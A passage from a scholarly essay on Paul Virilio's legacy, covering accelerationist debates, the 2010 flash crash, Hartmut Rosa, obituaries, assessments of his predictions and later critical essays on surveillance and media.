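Dery makes a better case that Virilio indirectly influenced Manuel DeLanda, who describes complex systems as machines that assemble themselves. He traces the influence through Deleuze and Guattari's *A Thousand Plateaus*, which draws on Virilio in its chapter on the "war machine", their term for a mobile form of organisation that originates outside the state. Dery quotes Virilio's remark that a revolutionary crowd stops being a cog in the machine and becomes a motor, a producer of speed. The influence is plausible, since DeLanda's first book was a history of warfare. But DeLanda is not usually counted as an accelerationist, and Mackay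 and Avanessian leave him out of their canon as well.

Land's circle also read *A Thousand Plateaus* and may have encountered some of Virilio's ideas through it, but there is little sign that this mattered. Williams points out that Deleuze and Guattari advised accelerating with care, to avoid total destruction, and that Land dropped this advice. Deleuze and Guattari give their strongest warnings of this kind in *A Thousand Plateaus*, but the slogan Land kept comes from the earlier *Anti-Oedipus*, which owes nothing to dromology.

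### Speed, acceleration and steering

When accelerationists do use Virilio's vocabulary, they use it to describe a mistake. Williams says that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". He argues that modern economies may move fast, but only within capitalist limits that never change, so Land remains stuck in a "merely dromological register". The subtitle of Srnicek and Williams's *On Cunning Automata* (2014) also uses the term, placing financial acceleration "at the Limits of the Dromological". For them, proper acceleration is "navigational", a process of exploration that can change course.

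Bratton (2013) made a similar move seven years after introducing *Speed and Politics*. In *Some Trace Effects of the Post-Anthropocene*, he wants "accelerationist" to refer more to a reckoning with the world after human dominance than to the "dromologic velocity" of small machines. He contrasts geological time with speed on a human scale, "the sort that so scandalizes Virilio". This view of Virilio is only half right. Virilio judged speed by what it does to human beings, but the speed of light, which is far beyond human scale, scandalised him most. The two men differ more clearly over what should happen to people. Bratton calls it the best possible news that, if "we" outlive the present age, we will not do so as humans, and Dery's word "appalled" seems about right here.

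Physics gives Williams and Srnicek some support. Acceleration includes a change of direction, so a car that takes a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour is accelerating. Steering therefore counts as acceleration. (Virilio ran speed and acceleration together, as Sokal and Bricmont complained, so the correction applies to him at least as much as to Land.)

Under this definition, braking is also acceleration, so a government that slowed the whole economy down would be accelerating it. A call for acceleration is then no longer a call to go faster. The manifesto's programme needs this technical definition, even though its appeal depends on the everyday meaning of the word.

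In *A Marxist heresy?*, a review of the anthology and Noys's book, the British philosopher David Cunningham reaches a similar conclusion without the physics, objecting that "speeding up" and "steering" are different things. He thinks the most important word in the manifesto is "repurposing". Williams and Srnicek want the left to take over existing infrastructure, including finance and logistics, and turn it to common ends. Marxists have long wanted this, calling it the appropriation of the means of production, and it requires no particular speed. The manifesto mentions high-frequency trading, the most obvious case of capitalist speed, but, as Noys observed, Williams and Srnicek are unwilling to endorse it.

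Cunningham also asks who would do the steering. The manifesto briefly mentions rebuilding class power and proposes a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of intellectuals that promoted free-market ideas after the Second World War. But it does not identify a group with both the means and the motive to take over the infrastructure. Kellner had made much the same complaint about Virilio, whose verdict on technology the accelerationists reversed.

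Other critics thought that Williams and Srnicek had given up too much. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land calls their separation of capitalism from technological acceleration "wholly artificial". In *Accelerationism and the Need for Speed*, Culp criticizes them from an anarchist position and insists that accelerationism without speed doesn't deserve the name. He wants a "partisan war machine" to carry it out. This brings him closer than most to the chapter in which Deleuze and Guattari used Virilio.

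### Obsolete Capitalism and the crash of 6 May 2010

One research collective, Obsolete Capitalism, did set out to build on Virilio openly. In the summer of 2015 it wrote a pamphlet about an Italian anthology on algorithms and capital. Its *Dromology, Bolidism and Marxist Accelerationism* (2017) proposes to adopt, expand and "twist" Virilio's dromology. It includes eleven "dromology archives" between chapters, intended as the start of an encyclopedia of speed. The entries range from a supersonic car and the lifts of the Shanghai Tower to industrial robots and Google.

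The collective hoped to give politics a vocabulary as exact as that of the fourteenth-century scholars of Merton College, Oxford, who worked out that a steadily accelerating body covers the same distance as one moving at its average speed for the same time, or d = ½(v₀ + v₁)t. They never get near that precision, but one archive contains a point that Virilio needed, which is that the human body suffers from acceleration and hardly at all from speed. A passenger moving at a constant speed doesn't feel the motion, while a fighter pilot in a tight turn may black out. If societies are at all similar, the harm comes from changes of pace, and a society with a fast but steady pace might be quite comfortable.

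Obsolete Capitalism call Virilio's position "technological fatalism". They read him as believing that only a crash can interrupt the speed of capital, and that automation already contains the crash. They suspect Marxist accelerationists of the same fatalism for expecting capitalism to collapse under its own momentum. The label is a little unfair, since Virilio told Armitage that resistance is always possible, but it describes how his examples usually end.

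The collective's best illustration is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss, all in little more than half an hour. They call it a typical "Virilian accident", enlarged by the very technique that produced it. Their facts are unreliable, however. They trace the crash to a futures contract on the company Procter & Gamble, whose shares did fall steeply, but the contract that mattered was a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The two American market regulators explained the sequence in a joint report that September:

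1. In an already nervous market, an investment firm started an automated program to sell a very large number of index futures. The program adjusted its pace to the recent volume of trading and ignored the price.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.
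3. Other traders, who profit from gaps between futures and share prices, carried the fall from Chicago to the stock exchanges.
4. An automatic safeguard halted the futures for a few seconds, and their price began to recover. Many firms had meanwhile withdrawn from trading in individual shares, some of which briefly sold for almost nothing.

Virilio's idea explains the second and third steps well. The failure was specific to this machinery because a seller based its sales on trading volume while other traders produced volume at enormous speed. Nobody could have followed events closely enough to intervene. Virilio was also right to look at programmed trading, which he used in 1997 as his example of the integral accident.

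Virilio would have been less help in explaining the first step, when someone chose a trading program that ignored the price. A more cautious setting might have prevented much of the damage, and other firms had decided in advance when their systems would stop trading. Obsolete Capitalism name one person, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao, whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with misleading the market by placing large orders and cancelling them. How much he contributed is disputed, but deliberate deception is hard to describe as an accident.

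The way the crash ended also fits Virilio's idea of the integral accident badly, because such an accident leaves nobody outside it to help. The crash stayed largely within American markets, and a trading pause of a few seconds helped to end it. Within weeks, regulators had introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

### Frenetic standstill

Those pauses also bear on the argument of the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who published *Social Acceleration* in German in 2005. Cunningham quotes his view that hardly any political steering of financial markets is now possible, because individuals and nation-states have become too slow for them. No official could have reacted in time on 6 May 2010. But officials and exchanges can build a delay into the system beforehand, so slow institutions have more power over fast markets than Rosa suggests.

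Rosa's theory is more careful than dromology because it separates faster technology from faster social change, and both from a faster pace of life. This lets him ask why people with time-saving machines have so little time. Someone who writes each message in half the time but answers three times as many spends 50% more time on messages, because the increase in messages outweighs the time saved on each. Virilio tended to treat all acceleration as one thing, so he had no way of making this calculation.

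Rosa's best-known phrase, "frenetic standstill" (*rasender Stillstand*), can be traced to Virilio. Rosa uses it for a condition in which everything speeds up and nothing fundamental changes. A Munich publisher had used the German phrase as the title of its 1992 edition of Virilio's *Polar Inertia*. The French title, *L'inertie polaire*, has no equivalent of "frenetic", so the wording comes from the German edition. Virilio had in mind a motionless body, like that of Howard Hughes in his hotel room, while Rosa describes a society that has lost its sense of direction.

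The American art historian Jonathan Crary gives a similar diagnosis in *24/7* (2013), where ceaseless production and consumption create an "ever more congealed and futureless present". Cunningham calls Virilio "the curmudgeonly godfather of all such accounts", citing two late books, *The Futurism of the Instant* and *The Great Accelerator*. These show that Virilio agreed with Rosa and Crary, but both came out in French after Rosa's study, so they could not have influenced it. *Polar Inertia* is much better evidence of influence on Rosa. Cunningham's review shows only a resemblance between Virilio and Crary, who also blames capitalism directly, which Virilio seldom did.

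Cunningham thinks that accelerationists ended up in the condition they wanted to escape. Around 1800, he explains, Europeans associated acceleration with the expectation of a different future. Once that expectation is gone, acceleration produces only new things that resemble the old ones, like new products in a shop. The French accelerationists of the 1970s celebrated this kind of change. Williams and Srnicek wanted to recover a real future, but they looked for it in the past, in Soviet cybernetics and Cybersyn, the computer network with which Salvador Allende's Chilean government tried to manage the economy in the early 1970s.

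In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, his November preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2025) says that very few accelerationists remain. The left-wing version has largely faded, he writes, but two others have survived. Some violent far-right activists use the word for attacks meant to hasten racial conflict. In the corporate world, "effective accelerationists" want to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, without regulation, so that consciousness or its successor can spread through the universe.

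Noys finds that, of the movement's sources, Deleuze and Nietzsche have lasted best, and he admits that he had underestimated Nietzsche. He does not mention Virilio, but he returns to Italian Futurism, on which he had cited *Speed and Politics* in 2014, as a warning against turning technology into a myth. He thinks the accelerationists mostly reversed the left's fear of technology, and so never properly examined who controls technology.

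## Obituaries and reassessments since 2018

Virilio died of cardiac arrest on 10 September 2018, aged 86. His family buried him privately on the 17th and announced his death the next day. That probably explains why *Paul Virilio (1932 – 2018)*, by the British political theorist Mark Lacy, gives the date as the 18th. In *La mort de Paul Virilio, urbaniste et philosophe*, the French philosopher and journalist Roger-Pol Droit (2018) thought the delay suited a man who distrusted the cult of acceleration.

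The French-speaking press covered Virilio's death widely. Dery complained that the US media "took next to no notice", and he listed the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times*, NPR and the *New Yorker*'s website as silent. He blamed American anti-intellectualism but allowed that he might have missed something. He wrote this within weeks of the death, and it is unclear whether those outlets covered it later.

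Smaller publications did respond. Public Seminar ran Bishop and Parikka's essay that September, and The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* (2018) followed in October. It admits that Virilio said little about jet lag, but it closely follows the structure of his concept of pure war, which is war without battles. "Pure jet lag" is the exhaustion of people whose body clocks are out of step although they haven't flown, such as those on endless shift work.

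### What kind of thinker?

Lotringer, who had introduced Virilio to English readers, made the largest claim when he called Virilio the most important philosopher of technology since Martin Heidegger. Earlier in the same sentence, he had said Virilio was not a philosopher. Heidegger held that the essence of technology lies in an underlying project rather than in making things. Lotringer found something comparable in Virilio's idea that an accident reveals what a machine really is.

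Lotringer ranks Virilio without naming any rivals. Gilbert Simondon explained in detail how engines and vacuum tubes develop as their parts come to work together, and Virilio never examined a machine that closely. Bernard Stiegler built a far more systematic philosophy than Virilio's on the idea that humans and their tools developed together. Armitage (2023) compares Virilio with Stiegler in *New Media, The Information Bomb, and The Overexposed City*. This comparison is more useful than one with Heidegger because Virilio and Stiegler both wrote about the internet.

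In his *Radical Philosophy* obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, the Italian semiotician Paolo Fabbri says that the French philosophical tradition never granted Virilio the title of philosopher. He adds that defenders who call him a "visionary" make matters worse. Fabbri prefers to see him as an intellectual and an experimenter with "a taste for the penultimate word", someone who stopped short of announcing the end. He thinks Virilio meant to provoke when he proposed a Ministry of Temporal Planning or world heritage status for the night. This is plausible for those two proposals, but Fabbri also includes the museum of accidents, an idea Virilio took seriously enough to stage an exhibition.

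Armitage calls Virilio "something of a concealed master", whose influence is significant though often unacknowledged. Unacknowledged influence leaves no citations, so it is very hard to tell from resemblance. The writers Armitage names as having developed Virilio's view published in *Cultural Politics*, a journal that Armitage founded and on whose board Virilio sat. This is evidence of a circle of readers more than of a concealed master. The geographer Stuart Elden makes a smaller and more convincing claim in *Paul Virilio (1932-2018)*, a post on his blog, Progressive Geographies. He says that he prefers the early books and draws on some of their ideas in his own work on territory, especially when he thinks about volume and terrain.

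### Testing the prophecies

The American critic David Levi Strauss wants to rank theorists by how well they predict the future, and he puts Virilio near the top. He credits Virilio with predicting the Gulf War, 9/11, the "Big Data surveillance state" and a coming Big Accident. Levi Strauss also sensibly thinks that theorists should be held accountable for failed predictions, but he doesn't apply this rule to Virilio.

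The Gulf War is the weakest of these examples. The list of works in Virilio's *La bombe informatique* (1998) dates his book on the war, *L'écran du désert*, to 1991, the year of the fighting. *War and Cinema* (1984) is a better candidate for a prediction. The Mexican writer Naief Yehya, in the same set of tributes, quotes its claim that "There is no war, then, without representation", and remembers thinking of Virilio in January 1991 as CNN showed pictures from a camera on a falling bomb. The quoted sentence is general enough to fit any war depicted by painters or publicized by a press office. The book as a whole prepared readers for what they would see on television, but that is different from predicting that Iraq would invade Kuwait or that the United States would respond.

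The case that Virilio predicted 9/11 is stronger. On 26 February 1993 a van bomb exploded under the World Trade Center and killed six people. Virilio wrote an essay about it at the end of March. After the 2001 attacks, a Colombian journal printed parts of the essay as *Nueva York delira* (2002), with the year misprinted as 1995. He saw that the bombers had meant to bring the tower down and kill tens of thousands. He thought that small groups, sure of television coverage, would now attack the centres of the world market. He warned that one man might soon do as much damage as a fleet of ships or aircraft.

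Virilio's account is specific about the kind of target, the scale and the role of television, but he was interpreting an attack that had just happened at the same building. McQuire says that Virilio anticipated the strategy of 2001, including the delay between the two planes that ensured the world would be watching the second. The reprinted passages support the point about publicity, but they don't describe hijacked planes or a timed second strike. Virilio expected the new destructive power to come from smaller charges and better explosives, whereas the hijackers used ordinary airliners full of fuel. His maxim that whoever invents the plane invents the plane crash would have been a better guide to their method.

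Virilio's admirers leave out his forecast, in the same essay, that the old war of mass armies might soon give way to lone mass killers and private bands. Since 2022, however, Russia and Ukraine have fought with hundreds of thousands of soldiers, trenches and artillery.

Virilio's early warnings about surveillance were mostly about cameras, and his warning about data came late. The digital media scholar Kuntsman (2019), in *Socio-Political Figurations of Our Digital Everyday*, describes the warnings in *The Information Bomb*, published in French in 1998, as "almost exclusively" visual. Virilio wrote there about webcams, live images and a "global optics". Companies now profile people mainly from searches, purchases and locations, which don't require images. Virilio did later write about the modelling of behaviour in *The University of Disaster*, in a passage that Cubitt rightly admires, but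 that book came out in French in 2007, when Google had been selling advertisements matched to people's searches for years.

Virilio sometimes made predictions that are easier to check. In an interview with *Le Monde* in September 1981, which Droit reproduces, he said that heads of state had only a few minutes in which to decide on nuclear war, and that because everything was accelerating, there would soon be no decision-maker at all. Forty-five years later, heads of state still have minutes to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, much as it did in the 1960s, because distance and gravity largely set the time. Virilio was right that the pressure was dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge that a missile warning was false. But Virilio assumed that a trend towards speed would continue.

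In another interview, about the financial crash, Virilio said that a billion people would have to leave their homes by 2040, a prediction specific enough to be tested. The United Nations refugee agency counted about 123 million forcibly displaced people at the end of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Virilio meant everyone who would have to move over three decades and included people displaced by the economy.

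Most of Virilio's warnings have no date. Levi Strauss counts the Big Accident among his successful predictions, although it hasn't happened. The closest event so far was in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents within hours. Virilio's idea describes the cause well, since one file reached all those machines almost at once. But less than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, and technicians could use the working ones to help repair the rest.

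Lacy unintentionally shows how vagueness protects predictions from being refuted. In the 1990s Virilio said that Europe and America should look to Africa to see their future. Lacy admits that it is unclear what this meant, then suggests gated communities or perhaps a new type of politician, and quotes a remark about Donald Trump. He regrets that Virilio published nothing about Trump, artificial intelligence or hybrid war in his last two years, but concludes that "really it's all there anyway", a claim that no event could disprove.

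Droit defends the warnings differently. He calls them a "catastrophisme d'éveil", a catastrophism meant to wake people up, and says Virilio never claimed to foresee the worst with certainty. The British theorist David Hill goes further in *Speed and Pessimism* (2020), arguing that thinking about the worst succeeds when the worst does not happen. This is reasonable, but it is the opposite of Levi Strauss's test. If a warning counts as prophecy when disaster strikes and as prevention when it doesn't, no outcome can count against Virilio.

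To get credit for prevention, Virilio would have had to tell people what to do, as programmers who warned about the year-2000 bug could by pointing to the two-digit dates that needed changing. Droit concedes that Virilio never explicitly said what should replace the present world, or how. It may be fairer to judge him as a diagnostician, as Morrow and Shields do, because a diagnosis can be checked against present conditions.

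### A moralist or an observer?

Wark writes that Virilio "was not a moralist" but someone who observed, speculated and created concepts. Wark also says he was "right about things we don't really want to know", such as hackers who shut down power stations and pilots in Nevada who steer armed drones on the other side of the world. Wark credits Virilio with the tactic of interrupting accelerating time and making pockets of stillness in the city. Paul Miller, the musician known as DJ Spooky, goes further in the Brooklyn Rail tributes, saying that Virilio wasn't especially concerned with ethics.

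Hill also rejects the word "moralist", but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks Virilio's work starts from ethics. He reads it alongside the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins when one person meets another face to face, before any rule or calculation. Virilio defined "trajectory" as going towards the other. On Hill's reading, speed does harm because it lets people see others without having to deal with them.

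Hill applies this to three cases. The first is the *hikikomori*, people in Japan who withdraw from society and stay at home for at least six months. The government estimated that there were about 700,000 of them in 2010. They resemble Howard Hughes as Virilio describes him, but Hill notes that the main studies don't blame digital technology. He argues instead that everyone else has become less welcoming, because a screen lets people look at others without letting them in. The suggestion is interesting, but the number of *hikikomori* isn't evidence for it.

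Hill next considers *Kony 2012*, a charity's video about the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony, which drew 100 million views in a week. People watched it on devices containing minerals from Congolese mines, where control of the minerals helps fuel the kind of violence the video condemned. Most of this argument comes from research on supply chains. Virilio's work adds the point that seeing distant events does not make people more able to affect them.

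His concept is more useful for understanding fitness trackers, of which companies shipped about 110 million in 2016. "Trajectory" distinguishes moving towards someone from moving to produce a number, and Hill can also explain that the companies collecting the number gain from it. However, joggers ran in circles before fitness trackers were sold, and many people run with friends.

Hill admits that his reading is "of Virilio if not entirely from Virilio", who rarely mentioned Levinas. Even so, it answers one of Kellner's complaints, that Virilio never stated the values by which he condemned technology. It also shows that Wark's portrait of Virilio as a pure observer is incomplete, because Virilio plainly preferred face-to-face contact to screens and a pure observer would have no reason to.

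Following the sociologist John Tomlinson, Hill concedes that contact through media is not inherently worse than meeting in person, and becomes harmful when people use it to avoid responsibility. This creates a difficulty, because the fault is then the evasion, which requires neither media nor speed. People can also avoid a beggar by walking across the street.

### The *Media Theory* essays

In 2019 the journal *Media Theory* published a special section of eight essays on Virilio. Dawes notes in his introduction, *Paul Virilio and Media Theory*, that critics object to the "totalizing logic" of Virilio's work, its tendency to treat everyone as subject to the same speed and surveillance. Several contributors try to correct this tendency.

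Kuntsman asks whose time is accelerating. Prisoners and refugees in detention centres have time forced on them, and faster communication may be what they lack. Overworked parents and gig workers have too little time. Kuntsman therefore sees speed as a privilege as well as a burden. Digital pictures can also stop circulating. A photograph of a war victim, for example, may circulate for a day and then sit forgotten on a server for years, where someone could still find it.

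Part of Kuntsman's reassessment corrects Virilio with his own concept of the velocity pyramid, which he tended to neglect in his later books. But Kuntsman's examples also undermine the pyramid. A delivery rider moves fast and has little power, while a landlord can make a tenant wait for months. Power depends on who controls the pace, so this part of the theory needs a measure other than speed. Kuntsman also replaces Virilio's visual account of surveillance with one based on data.

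In *(Dark) Pure War* (2019), the media scholar Armond Towns argues that Virilio wrote about surveillance as if it threatened "everyone" equally, although many of his examples came from colonial or racial wars. Drawing on Simone Browne's history of the surveillance of Black people, Towns proposes the term "dark pure war" for an unending war against non-white populations. He says this war continued in the United States after the Civil War through segregation, ghettos and mass imprisonment. States tested methods of surveillance on people of colour before extending them to everyone else.

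His best example is the gunfire locator. Police departments place microphones on rooftops and street lights, and software compares the moments at which three of them pick up a shot. Sound travels about 330 metres a second in freezing air, so a microphone that picks up the shot one second before another is about 330 metres closer to it. Chicago installed the sensors mainly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, where the data then made crime look like a property of the place and left out poverty and unemployment. The manufacturer, ShotSpotter, advertised a 29% fall in daily gunfire incidents in Oakland between 2012 and 2017. Towns replies that this is a correlation, since crime fell in many cities. (Chicago stopped using the system in 2024.)

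Towns replaces more of Virilio's thinking than he repairs. Virilio's concept of pure war grew out of nuclear deterrence, whereas Towns traces his version to slavery and colonialism and includes actual killing in it. Virilio's "endo-colonisation" would have given Towns a closer starting point. Towns ends by playing on two senses of "race" in dromology, the contest and the racial category, and argues that Western thought has long treated faster technology as a sign of racial superiority. That historical claim deserves attention, but the pun works only in English, because the French word for the contest is *course*.

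McQuire begins with an experiment from October 1974, when Georges Perec spent three days in the Place Saint-Sulpice in Paris writing down the buses, birds and passers-by. Virilio had commissioned the text and appears in it, on his way to the cinema. In 2001 Virilio compared Perec's method to a surveillance camera. McQuire contrasts Perec, who knew that he could not record everything and joked about it, with promoters of big data, who write as if enough sensors could.

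McQuire accepts Virilio's analysis of the city under surveillance but rejects his conclusion that "Only critique is possible right now". This improves on Virilio's position, because the analysis doesn't depend on his fatalism. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition the same year McQuire's essay appeared, but McQuire says little about such measures. He also overstates one danger when he describes China's social credit system as producing a single score for everything people do. The system has mostly been a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes.

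Cubitt revises Virilio most deeply, in an essay on ecology. In Virilio's late work, software that simulates disasters and predicts behaviour is the source of power and not merely its instrument. Cubitt thinks it far more likely that such modelling grew out of crisis management after the 1973 oil shock and extends the economic integration that Virilio believed it had replaced. He calls Virilio "a prophet for the wealthy world" because data analysts have little interest in most people, although governments still track the movements of the poor in case of war or climate disaster. He also argues that glitches, economic errors and inventive audiences limit the power that Virilio attributed to media.

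These changes replace a machine that runs itself with capitalism and its conflicts. Cubitt keeps Virilio's ambition to think about the whole planet at once, and asks whether anyone can do so without imposing one group's view on everybody else. He is less critical of Virilio's idea that fast simulations use up the time in which people might avoid a disaster. Climate models are a strong counterexample, because they gave governments decades of warning.

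### The collected works

Armitage expected Virilio to become better known, particularly in continental Europe, and French publishing has given that prediction a little support. According to the Fondation Cartier, Éditions du Seuil released *La fin du monde est un concept sans avenir. Œuvres (1957–2010)* on 13 October 2023. It contains his first twenty-two essays and some unpublished work, with notes by the architect Jean Richer. The title, "The end of the world is a concept without a future", fits Fabbri's reading of Virilio better than the view of him as a prophet of doom. The volume will make it easier to follow how his concepts changed from book to book.

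The Fondation Cartier marked the publication with an evening of talks. The guests included Eyal Weizman and a particle physicist, although Sokal and Bricmont had criticized Virilio's use of physics. In January 2024 the Beaux-Arts de Paris' *The end of the world is a concept without a future* (2024) announced a discussion that connected the volume with accelerationist thinking, which one of the speakers was teaching that year. The accelerationists had left Virilio out of their canon, so the connection came from his later readers.

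His daughter, Sophie Virilio, promotes his ideas through an annual journal, *Dromologie*. Richer, who works in heritage conservation, is trying to turn one of them, "grey ecology", into a way of practising architecture. Virilio used the term for the way speed pollutes distances by making the world feel smaller. Richer wants planners to take time into account when they transform cities. Heritage conservation is a sensible field in which to try the idea, because conservation architects already have to decide how quickly a street may change.
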